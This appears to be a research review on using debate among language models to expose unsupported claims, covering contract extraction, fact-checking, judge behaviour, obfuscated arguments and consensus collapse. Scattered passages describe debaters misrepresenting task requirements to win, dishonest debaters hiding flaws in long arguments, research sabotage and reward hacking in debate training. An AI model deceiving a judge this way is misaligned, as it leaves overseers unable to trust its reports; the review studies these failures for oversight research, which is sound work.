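A debate of any design can expose an unsupported claim only if an opponent can find the flaw and state it. How often opponents can do this depends on the kind of error. Models are fairly good at noticing that a source contains nothing to support a claim, but much worse at noticing that it supports a slightly different claim. Some errors leave nothing in the text to challenge.

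### Seven errors and the questions that expose them

In CLAIR-Fin, Faria and colleagues give the opponent six categories of attack: numbers, scope, period, cause, gaps in citation, and "visual over-precision", which means treating a rough reading of a chart as an exact figure. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) wrote questions for a model that checks clauses extracted from contracts. The table below draws on both and adds internal contradiction. Its examples are hypothetical.

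| Error | Example | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The survey counts 240 permits for solar panels, and the claim gives 340. | Does this exact figure, in this unit, appear in the source? |
| Overstated scope | A finding about new houses becomes a finding about all houses. | Which limit or exception in the source is missing from the claim? |
| Wrong period | The claim gives the 2022 count as the count for 2024. | Does the source state this date, or did the model infer it? |
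| Causal overclaim | Permits rose after a subsidy began, and the claim credits the subsidy. | Does the source assert a cause, or only a sequence of events? |
| Missing or irrelevant citation | A claim about households cites a survey of permits. | Which sentence in the cited source establishes this? |
| False precision | A bar that reaches about a third of the way up a chart becomes "33.7%". | Does the source print this figure, or did someone estimate it? |
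| Internal contradiction | One paragraph reports that permits doubled, and another that they rose from 200 to 300. | Can both sentences be true? |

Some of Yadav and Gurugubelli's questions concern where a model got a value as well as whether it is right. For an amount of money, the question is whether the contract states it word for word or whether it is "a plausible prior assumption" about such clauses. Models are trained on many contracts that cap liability at $5 million or $10 million, and may supply such a figure when the contract has none. Other questions concern small differences in wording, such as "30 days" versus "one month" in a notice period, or "may" versus "shall". Outside the law, a similar error turns "may reduce costs" into "reduces costs".

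False precision is easy to overlook because the figure is nearly right. In one question Faria and colleagues used, a chart suggests values of about 4.5% and 4.0%, while a table in the same report gives 4.22% and 3.97%. Even with debate, CLAIR-Fin's answers were least faithful to the evidence when they relied on charts alone (0.850, compared with 0.915 for prose and tables together).

A system that debates each claim separately, as CLAIR-Fin does, needs another check for internal contradictions.

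### Invented clauses and misstated clauses

Faria and colleagues don't report how many errors of each type their opponent caught. Yadav and Gurugubelli come closer to doing so in their experiments on contracts.

Yadav and Gurugubelli used CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts in which experts have marked 41 types of clause. For each contract and each type, a model either extracts the clause or reports that the contract has none. It can invent a clause, miss one, or find the right clause and misstate its content. They sorted the 41 types into four groups: numeric (such as caps on liability), temporal (such as expiry dates), obligations and entitlements (such as non-compete clauses), and factual (such as the names of the parties). They first ran four models without debate, three times each, which produced 249,252 decisions.

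Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each correctly located clause against the experts' version and counted an error if any amount, date, modal verb, negation or exception differed. The four models had similar overall error rates, from 50.9% to 56.5% of the clauses they located. The rates varied far more by type of clause, with every model misstating about two-thirds or more of numeric clauses and obligations but only about a third of temporal clauses. An obligation may have conditions, exceptions and limits that the model must all preserve, whereas an expiry date is a single value.

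These rates probably overstate the number of errors a lawyer would care about. Nobody checked Gemini's verdicts against those of human experts, and it labelled 62% to 71% of the errors as differences of scope. The models had instructions to extract every exception and cross-reference, so a model that quoted more of the contract than the experts had marked may have counted as wrong.

Gemini's labels also show whether a model tended to add conditions or drop them. Yadav and Gurugubelli calculate the fraction of a model's errors that added a condition minus the fraction that dropped one. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B each misstated about 52% of clauses, but GPT-5.2 tended to add conditions (+0.161) and Qwen tended to drop them (−0.202). An opponent exposes an added condition by asking for the passage that contains it. Exposing a dropped condition takes more work, because the opponent has to read the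 contract for conditions that the extraction lacks.

Yadav and Gurugubelli then built a debate around these results. All the agents ran on one small open model, a version of Gemma 4.

1. A Skeptic challenges the extraction with the questions for that group of clauses.
2. A Supporter defends the extraction using only word-for-word quotations from the contract.
3. If the Skeptic reports in the first round that the extraction comes from the wrong clause, another agent extracts it afresh, once.
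4. If the Skeptic and the Supporter still disagree after two rounds, an Arbiter breaks the tie and favours the original answer unless the evidence against it is strong.
5. A Verifier searches the contract independently.
6. A Judge reads everything and decides, subject to two rules.

The Judge may add a clause that the original answer called absent only if the Verifier has found it in the contract and the debate ended in agreement that it exists. The Judge may remove a clause without such agreement, but not if the Verifier has found it. Yadav and Gurugubelli made additions harder because models in their first experiment tended to invent clauses more often than they missed them. Llama 3.3 was an exception, reporting 7.7% of absent clauses as present and missing 18.0% of those that existed. The Gemma model made both errors at about the same rate (15.4% and 15.8%).

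The debate was tested once, on 120 contracts. The number of invented clauses fell 45%, from 524 to 287, while the number of misstated clauses went from 642 to 641.

| Group | Clauses misstated, four models without debate | Fall in rate of invented clauses after debate, Gemma | Decisions changed by debate, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 66.8–74.3% | 3.6 points | 13.8% |
| Obligation or entitlement | 64.8–73.6% | 8.2 points | 14.2% |
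| Factual | 36.0–46.9% | 5.8 points | 4.2% |
| Temporal | 29.0–35.1% | 2.4 points | 9.9% |

Obligations gained most, as Yadav and Gurugubelli had predicted. Numeric clauses gained less than factual ones, although they were one of the two groups with the most misstatements. In obligations, the questions moved the error-direction score from −0.078 to −0.014, making dropped and added conditions nearly equal in number. But the share of existing clauses that the system both found and stated correctly rose only from 41.8% to 43.3%.

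Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that a Skeptic can establish that a clause doesn't exist by searching for it and finding nothing. To correct the content of a real clause, the Skeptic has to read it differently from the model that extracted it, but here both were the same model with the same assumptions. The procedure also extracts text again only when the whole clause is wrong, so it isn't well suited to restoring a missing exception.

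It is less clear that argument produced the improvement. The Skeptic and the Supporter agreed by the end in 99.94% of cases, and 87.9% of the debates finished in one round. The Verifier's separate search and the two rules may account for much of the improvement, but Yadav and Gurugubelli did not test the system with individual parts removed to measure what each contributed. They also state in the abstract that targeted questions outperform generic ones, but leave that comparison for future work.

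### Opposing sides, the same evidence

If debaters bring new documents as well as new arguments, either could explain an improvement. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) ruled out new documents as the explanation by giving everyone the same evidence. In its system, DebateCV, one debater supports a claim and another tries to refute it. After each round, a moderator summarizes the arguments and either asks for another round or gives a verdict of supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence.

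The test used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organizations had investigated. He and colleagues ran the system once with the evidence the human fact-checkers had used and once with evidence a program had retrieved. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o mini.

| Method | Model that gives the verdict | Accuracy, fact-checkers' evidence | Accuracy, retrieved evidence |
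|---|---|---|---|
| One model | GPT-4o | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| Majority vote of three | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| Two models cooperating | GPT-4o | 75.2% | 57.0% |
| Debate | GPT-4o | 75.8% | 57.4% |
| One model, with training | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| Debate, with trained moderator | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4% | 72.0% |

With the fact-checkers' evidence, debate was 11.6 percentage points more accurate than a single GPT-4o. Two cooperating models did almost as well, judging only three fewer claims correctly (0.6 points). Most of the benefit therefore came from having more than one model work through the evidence, and making them take opposite sides added very little.

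Training had a larger effect. He and colleagues trained the Llama moderator on debates about 3,068 other claims, including examples in which a corrected explanation replaced its original mistake, and its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 83.4%. A single Llama model trained on the task without debates reached 80.4%, so debate added 3.0 points here, and 1.8 with retrieved evidence. The trained moderator also gave the right verdict on 65.0% of claims when it had no evidence, so some of its accuracy must come from what it already knew or from having learned which verdicts are common.

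An opponent can supply evidence that a single model misses. In one example, the claim was that New Zealand's abortion law does not require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. A single model accepted this because parliament had rejected an amendment that would have imposed such a duty. In the debate, the opposing side quoted a passage of the law that already imposed it, which was why parliament had considered the amendment redundant. Debate can also show that evidence is lacking. Another claim was that the premier of the Australian state of Victoria had sold water rights to China. Each debater had to give its best case, and both relied on speculation, so the moderator correctly ruled that there wasn't enough evidence.

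### Opposing sides, different evidence

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets one debater retrieve passages from a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other search the web. Each gets three documents per search, answers, reads the other's answer, and may then rewrite its query before searching again. A program scores each answer on how much of it the documents support and how directly it addresses the claim. The debate ends when the debaters agree and both scores are high enough. If that hasn't happened after three rounds, a judge decides.

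Rewriting a search query can turn up support for a claim that first looks unsupported. For a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott, the first searches found his runs batted in for single seasons, and the debaters reported that they had too little information. A search for his career total then found it was 1,860.

Jeong and colleagues tested Tool-MAD on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking collections, including AVeriTeC. With GPT-4o mini, its average accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 47.0% for the model alone. An earlier debate system without documents reached 52.9%, and one that retrieved documents once, before the debate, reached 68.0%. Llama 3.3 scored 58.4% alone and 74.0% in Tool-MAD, but debate without documents lowered its accuracy to 45.9%.

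They also varied the debaters' tools. These are the averages over the four collections:

| Debaters' tools | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither has a tool | 51.8% |
| One searches the web, the other has no tool | 55.1% |
| One searches Wikipedia, the other has no tool | 61.1% |
| Both search the web | 62.9% |
| Both search Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| One searches each | 71.0% |

Tool-MAD outperformed GPT-4o mini alone by 24 points. Debate without tools accounts for about 5 of those points, giving both debaters the same tool adds about 11, and giving them different tools adds another 8. Most of the gain therefore depends on documents, and only a small part seems to come from challenges prompting better searches. When debaters kept searching for the original claim instead of rewriting their queries, accuracy fell by 2.0 and 2.5 points on two collections, by 1.0 on a third, and not at all on the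 fourth. These differences may be due to chance, since the margin of error with 200 claims per collection is about 6 points either way.

Jeong and colleagues did not test a single model that reads the documents from both tools, so their results can't show how well the documents would work without a debate. They did test one model that could search Wikipedia, but it scored only 44.0%, less than the same model without a tool, which they attribute to irrelevant or incomplete documents. Still, taken with the results from DebateCV, their results suggest that a second reading of the evidence adds several points, that new and different evidence adds more, and that opposition itself adds little.

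### When competition hides errors

Assigning sides can also make a judge miss errors. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, studied the task of deciding whether a GPT-4 response contains a mistake. The responses were math problems written to meet certain requirements, checks of statements against evidence, and judgments about whether a question has an answer.

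Different models made different mistakes on this task. Always choosing whichever of two models was right would reduce errors by 18% to 77%, depending on the models and the task. Debate should be a way to make that choice. In the competitive version, the debaters took opposite positions and tried to persuade a judge, which was the same model as one of the debaters.

Chen and colleagues measure success mainly by the F2 score,

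F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*),

where *P* (precision) is the share of alarms that are correct and *R* (recall) is the share of errors caught, or the catch rate. The formula gives more weight to the catch rate. For GPT-4o mini alone, the average score was 82.2. In competitive debate with Llama 3.1 70B it was 56.4, and with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only 24.9.

Chen and colleagues also give F1 scores, which weight *P* and *R* equally. From the two scores together, one can work out both quantities. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, alone and then as the judge of a competitive debate in which it argued against Llama:

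| Task | Errors caught, alone | Errors caught, debate | Alarms that were correct, alone | Alarms that were correct, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 98% | 64% | 66% | 67% |
| Checks against evidence | 88% | 62% | 66% | 70% |
| Whether a question has an answer | 78% | 37% | 64% | 73% |

In other experiments, critics mainly kept judges from endorsing wrong answers, but here the debater defending the response often talked the judge out of a correct objection. When Chen and colleagues read the transcripts, they found debaters who misrepresented the task's requirements to suit their side or stated weak points with great confidence.

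They explain this with a simple model of the judge. Before the debate, the judge has some log-odds Λ₀ that the response contains an error. Each debater's message adds an amount that depends on how much likelier that message is if there really is an error, so that

Λ = Λ₀ + *l*(A) + *l*(B).

If each debater would make the same speech whether or not the response was sound, both added terms are zero and the judge learns nothing from the debate. This can be a stable outcome when debaters care only about winning, so competition alone doesn't guarantee any improvement. Chen and colleagues accept that competition can still help, as Khan and colleagues found.

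Their alternative is collaborative debate, in which debaters are told to supply evidence the other has missed, accept the other's good points and look for weaknesses in their own case. A program checks that quotations match the source exactly. Models debate only if their first answers differ. Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that collaboration is at least as good as competition, but the proof assumes that the debaters want to inform the judge. It also compares the best stable outcome of collaboration with the worst one of competition, so much of the result follows from the definitions.

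The experiments are better evidence. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini had an F2 score of 81.0 alone, 62.1 in competitive debate with Llama and 83.5 in collaborative debate. The improvement over the single model is small, and the score was only 79.4 when its partner was the weaker Mistral Small. F2 also favours flagging many responses as wrong. If 60% of responses contain errors, a program that flags every response scores 88.

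Deliberate flaws in research are harder to detect than ordinary mistakes. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate did little or no better than a lone judge at detecting deliberate flaws.

### Omissions

Challenges can miss omissions because a challenge needs a claim to dispute. If a contract summary leaves out the cap on liability but every sentence in it is accurate, an opponent that checks the sentences one by one will find no error.

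Yadav and Gurugubelli's system can detect some omissions because it has a fixed list of 41 clause types. The original model must state whether each type is present or absent, and the Skeptic can challenge "absent" like any other claim. After the debate, the Gemma model still missed 14.4% of existing clauses (about 220), down from 15.8% (about 240). The rule that makes additions difficult keeps out invented clauses but also makes omissions harder to repair.

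This problem can be easy to overlook when a model rarely invents clauses. Of the four models in the first experiment, Llama 3.3 invented the fewest clauses and was the most accurate at deciding whether a clause was present, but it missed 52.8% of numeric clauses.

Most reports have no list of what they should contain. One solution is to write such a list from the question and the sources before reading the report, then turn each item the report lacks into a claim, such as "the survey gives no figure for flats". The debate can test that claim against the survey. The debate will still miss any omission that isn't on the list.

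### Evidence that no debater has

An opponent also can't expose an error without access to the evidence against it. Missing or poor evidence lowered DebateCV's accuracy far more than debate raised it. With GPT-4o as moderator, accuracy was 75.8% with the fact-checkers' evidence, 57.4% with retrieved evidence and 41.6% with none.

A debate can also reach the right verdict on poor evidence, in which case the verdict is itself an unsupported claim. AVeriTeC has a second measure that counts a correct verdict only if the retrieved evidence is similar enough to the fact-checkers' evidence. The trained version of DebateCV scored 54.4% on this measure and 72.0% on ordinary accuracy, so for 88 of the 500 claims the verdict was right but the evidence fell below the threshold. Some of that evidence may have been adequate, because the threshold depends on overlap in wording.

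Evidence can also be out of date. One claim in Jeong and colleagues' test concerned the head of the police department in Fort Myers, Florida. The official answer was that the evidence supported the claim, but the debater with web search found that the police chief had recently died. The claim had been true when it was originally checked. Because it gave no date, the debaters were in effect answering a different question. If all the debaters share a false assumption, they may not run a search at all.

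### Arguments too long to check

In the counting example from *AI safety via debate*, Bob can always tell which half of Alice's count is wrong, so he leads the judge to a single number. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, where this strategy fails. A dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains an error. The opponent has good reason to reject the conclusion but can't locate the error, perhaps because the dishonest debater doesn't know where it is either.

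Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be correct, and the opponent thinks each is 99% likely to be. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument is probably wrong, but any step the opponent picks for inspection will almost certainly be correct, so the argument will look to the judge much like a sound one of the same length.

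Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, but that these arguments may still have to be small relative to the computation used in training. They thought many important decisions couldn't rest on arguments of that kind. They suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find, or for reasons to trust what models have learned without checking each case by debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as something debate needs.

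Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a debate protocol in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each but doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues on that claim. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without using much more computation than its opponent.

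The main assumption is stability, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The 100-step argument fails this condition, because raising the probability that each step is correct from 99% to 99.9% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 90%. An argument with several independent lines of support is more likely to meet the condition. The guarantee is a theorem about debaters that play the game well, so it doesn't show that existing models would do so when told to.

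This problem matters more for conclusions that depend on a long calculation or on many sources than for claims that cite a single passage, which the opponent can read in full.

### False alarms

A critic can also object to a sound claim. One claim in DebateCV correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The debater told to refute it argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties, October 27. The moderator rejected this argument, but a less careful one might have marked the claim as disputed.

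He and colleagues found that an untrained moderator often gave a neutral verdict when the evidence did settle the matter. With retrieved evidence, a single Llama model wrongly chose "conflicting evidence" at a rate of 12.6%. In debate, the untrained Llama moderator did so at a rate of 26.2%, even though it was right more often overall. Arguments for both sides seem to have made the evidence look more evenly balanced than it was. Training the moderator reduced the rate to 1.5%.

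For contracts, roughly three in ten of the changes debate made were mistaken, despite the rules meant to prevent this. Debate changed 12.8% of the 4,920 decisions about whether a clause was present, or about 630, but the number of correct decisions rose by only about 256. Each change either corrected a wrong decision or reversed a correct one, so about 443 changes were right and 187 were wrong.

False alarms matter most when most of a text's claims are supported. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims lack support, and that a critic finds 40 of them but also objects to 10% of the other 950. It then raises 95 false alarms. If each objection leads to a deletion, the text loses more than two supported claims for every unsupported one.

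## What later rounds add to the first challenge

An objection to a sound claim does little harm if the defender can answer it in a later round. In the solar panel example, the second model might have overlooked a table at the back of the survey that gives the share of households with panels. The first model could then quote the table, and the claim would stand. A later round can also bring in a document that nobody had at the start, or let the critic examine a claim that the defender has rewritten. But every extra turn gives a debater another chance to abandon a correct position because others disagree with it. More rounds should therefore help only to the extent that debaters give way to good challenges and hold out against bad ones.

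### Rebuttals before a judge

Elasky and colleagues measured what rebuttals add when the judge is weaker than the debaters. One strong model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family judged the answer. In the full debate, both sides made further speeches after the critic's first statement. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A program can check the answers to both, so Elasky and colleagues knew which verdicts were right.

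Each judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct answers and one for recognizing incorrect ones. A judge that accepts every answer scores badly. The table shows two gains in points out of 100. "Full debate" is the gain over open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer unopposed. "Critic's opening" is the gain from showing the judge the answer and the critic's first statement instead of the answer alone.

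| Debater | Judge | Task | Full debate | Critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The small changes in the other two could be due to chance, although a real gain of less than about 3 to 5 points could also have gone undetected. In the three where debate helped, judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected right answers about as often. An unopposed proposer makes a judge more willing to agree whether or not the answer is right. The critic gives the judge a specific reason to reject the answer, such as an input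 on which the program fails.

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's statement instead of summarizing it. Neither condition was met in the two pairings without a gain. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at classifying answers than the judge alone, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. In a review of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. The judges in the successful pairings did so in 78% to 100% of cases.

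The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because in each of the five pairings either both held or both failed. It's also unclear how much the checking contributed. In the successful pairings, judges that saw the critic scored within 3 points of it, so a program that adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well as the judges.

Debate's gain over consultancy depends on the judge and its instructions. The judge's original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the answer. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points with the original instructions and 1.9 points without them. The 1.9-point gain could be due to chance. The judge's score in debate stayed between 83 and 85 throughout, so the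 gain shrank because judges got better at assessing an answer without a critic.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, the score was 84.6 after the critic's opening and 83.3 after the full debate. Some verdicts got worse after the rebuttals. In some debates that Elasky and colleagues read, the judge first accepted an answer that both debaters supported, then rejected it after reading the rebuttals. The judge had often invented a counterexample and made arithmetic mistakes while working through it.

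This is good evidence that a judge who can see the whole problem needs only one sound criticism. It is weaker evidence about debates over the claims in a text, because Elasky and colleagues did not let the debaters change position. A proposer could not withdraw its answer, narrow it or find better support for it, which are the main uses of a reply when the aim is to correct a text. The problems were also self-contained, so the debaters had no new documents to bring into later speeches.

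### A setting in which rebuttals helped

A team at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies how to supervise AI systems, did find a benefit from rebuttals. It measured whether the answers that do best in a debate are more often correct, rather than whether the judge's verdicts are. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 criticisms of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The team used these estimates to calculate how accurate a system would be if it drew several answers and kept the one that did best, a method called best-of-N selection. Drawing more answers before choosing imitates the pressure of training a model to win debates, but it costs about $500 per question.

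On programming problems, harder selection without a critic favoured answers that convinced the judge more often but were right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of the test that Elasky and colleagues used. But on mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean, rebuttals lowered accuracy and made the judge more favourable to the proposer.

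To check whether the debates helped only because they contained more text, the team let the proposer write extra reasoning, about as much as the longest debate used. This helped less than debate did on programming and puzzles, but more on proofs. Choosing the most effective criticisms and rebuttals, rather than random ones, made no clear difference to accuracy.

These results may differ from those of Elasky and colleagues because the judges differed. Arcadia Alignment's judge had to give its verdict without working through the problem first, so it couldn't test a criticism for itself and had more to gain from the proposer's reply. The debaters couldn't reason privately either, and critics often raised and retracted several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious of the real one too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) likewise found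 that a rebuttal turn partly made up for a weakened judge, although the rebuttals came to rely on capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals may therefore be most useful to a judge that can't check a criticism, but such a judge is also easier to mislead, as happened with the proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so the differences between subjects are tentative.

### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

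In a round-robin discussion there is no judge to persuade, and later rounds matter only through their effect on the debaters. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tried to separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several answers to count. They gave seven sets of questions to five copies of a model. They then compared a majority vote taken before any discussion with votes taken after two, three and five rounds. These are the average accuracies for two small models:

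| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote before discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote before discussion was the most accurate, and accuracy fell as the discussion went on. Much of Qwen's decline came from arithmetic, where the first vote was right 99% of the time and the vote after five rounds 67%. Du and colleagues had found that accuracy on arithmetic rose over the discussion with an early ChatGPT model, so the effect depends heavily on the model and the questions.

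Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the weights they used in their study of names. A debater's weights again determine how likely it is to give each answer, but the debater now adds 1 to an answer's weight for every debater who gave it. Under these assumptions, a debater's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, which goes up and down even though the gambler can't expect to gain or lose by playing on.

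For example, suppose three copies of a model each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. They answer independently, and then each copy adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every copy that gave it, including itself. This raises each copy's total weight from 5 to 8.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
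|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75.0% |

Multiplying each belief in the last column by its probability and adding the results gives exactly 60%. Discussion has made the copies more alike, and in most cases more confident in the right answer, but on average no more likely to be right. It has also slightly lowered the accuracy of majority voting, from 64.8% to 64.2%, because the same lucky or unlucky draw has now influenced all three copies.

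The theorem requires the debaters a copy reads to have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as that copy. This is true of identical copies that all read one another. In a mixed panel, a weak model can improve by reading stronger ones, but Choi and colleagues show that a suitably defined collective belief is still not expected to increase.

The most important assumption for claim checking is that a debater counts answers without examining the reasons for them, so a right answer and a wrong one have the same influence. This assumption fails when debaters verify a challenge. For example, if one debater quotes the survey and the others check the quotation, that debater's answer can outweigh two unsupported ones.

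Choi and colleagues tested how much such an advantage could help by using the answer key to stop any copy from changing a correct answer. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.9%. Nobody has an answer key in practice, so they also tried using the majority's answer in its place. In one version, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous majority, and in another it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. These versions reached 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary discussion but below the 76.9% from a vote with no discussion.

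### What a checked challenge changes

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, extend this model by adding a term for verification. Besides the weight an answer gains from each debater who gives it, it gains some weight *W* from evidence that supports it. Verification then raises the belief in the right answer only if

*W*(right answer) / *W*(all answers) > current belief in the right answer.

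Suppose only one of the three copies in the example gave the right answer. That answer now has 4 of the 8 units of weight. If the other copies check a quotation that supports it, and this adds 2 units, its weight becomes 6 out of 10 and belief in it rises from 50% to 60%. If the checking adds one unit to each answer, belief stays at 50%. Unreliable checking can also lower belief in the right answer. When 80% of the weight added by checking goes to the right answer, belief in it rises if it started at 50% but falls if it started at 90%. In this model, another round of imperfect checking is most useful for claims that are still in doubt.

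The *W* terms are bookkeeping quantities that nobody can observe inside a language model. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested whether debaters respond to good reasons when the available answers stay fixed. They took correct and incorrect arguments of equal length and removed every mention of the answer. For both of the small models tested, on both sets of questions, the model favoured the right answer more after reading the correct argument than after reading the incorrect one, so the debaters were doing more than counting how many others supported each answer. In another test, three messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% on average. This result is less informative, because a model that agrees with any repeated message would also improve.

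Zhao and colleagues also separated the effect of discussion from that of the final step, in which a vote and a judging model choose the answer. This step raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5% when applied to the debaters' first answers. Accuracy reached 78.3% when the step followed two rounds of discussion and 78.5% when it followed three, so nearly all the benefit of discussion came by the second round. These panels used slightly altered versions of one model, some chosen because they tended to get different questions right, so identical copies might gain less.

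Later rounds also reduced the variety of answers. One group of four Qwen debaters answered 300 exam questions. At first, at least one debater was right on 252 questions, and the majority was right on 217. After five rounds, both figures were 229. Discussion had moved the majority to the right answer on some questions, but on at least 23 others the right answer had disappeared from the panel, so no vote could recover it. A system that saves only the final round would also lose any record that a debater had given that answer.

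### Debaters who grow more certain

If debaters responded mainly to the quality of arguments, at least one side should often lose confidence as a debate proceeds. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested this in 60 debates among ten models, all now old. The models argued assigned sides of six policy questions in an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, they privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the average rating should be 50.

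In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the models' average rating of their own chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had read the other's case, to 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with a rating of at least 75%. Models were still overconfident when they debated identical copies of themselves, and their average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told each model that its chance was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

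The ratings concern winning a policy debate, and a debater may expect to win without believing the position it argues. Each model also gave its rating just after writing its own speech and before reading the opponent's latest one, which could raise the ratings somewhat but doesn't explain why they kept rising. The lesson for claim checking is to ignore a debater's confidence when deciding whether a challenge has failed. If a debate ends only when one side expects to lose, it might never end.

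Models can also give in too easily. Singapore's research agency A*STAR describes a test called DuET-PD, in which models face several turns of persuasion toward both right and wrong answers. Under conversational pressure, GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 55.85% to 27.32%.

Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes a University of Arizona experiment in which people repeated false statements to seven models. The models were older, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, so their ranking has little current value. All seven were easier to sway on obscure topics. Some went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so the outcome depended on when the conversation stopped. Four of the seven corrected their errors every time they were given a second chance. Willingness to revise is therefore useful or harmful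 depending on whether the first answer was right, and a test of firmness has to measure both cases.

### Corrections and collapses

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, did measure both. Three copies of a model answered a multiple-choice question independently and then discussed it for three rounds. Li and colleagues call it a correction when a wrong majority becomes right, and a collapse when a right majority becomes wrong. The result for one model, GLM-4.6, on 200 questions shows why final accuracy isn't enough:

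| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 146 | 6 |
| Wrong at first | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, but 11 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. How often a model revises its answers doesn't indicate whether the revisions fix errors or introduce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, yet discussion eliminated 2.2% of Sonnet's correct majorities and 8.5% of Llama's.

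Of 6,925 debates, 253 ended in collapse. One way to prevent collapses is to ignore the discussion and keep the first majority. For the open models, which account for 6,525 of the debates, this would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections. It would make sense only for someone who considers a collapse at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction.

By this count, discussion raised accuracy by 553 questions, or 8.5 percentage points. That seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, who found that discussion did no better than an initial vote. Ties may explain part of the difference. When three copies gave three different answers, Li and colleagues used the alphabetically first answer as the majority. If the copies later agreed on the right answer, the table counts a correction even though there was no wrong majority. In a subset of the records, about one in ten majorities came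 from this rule.

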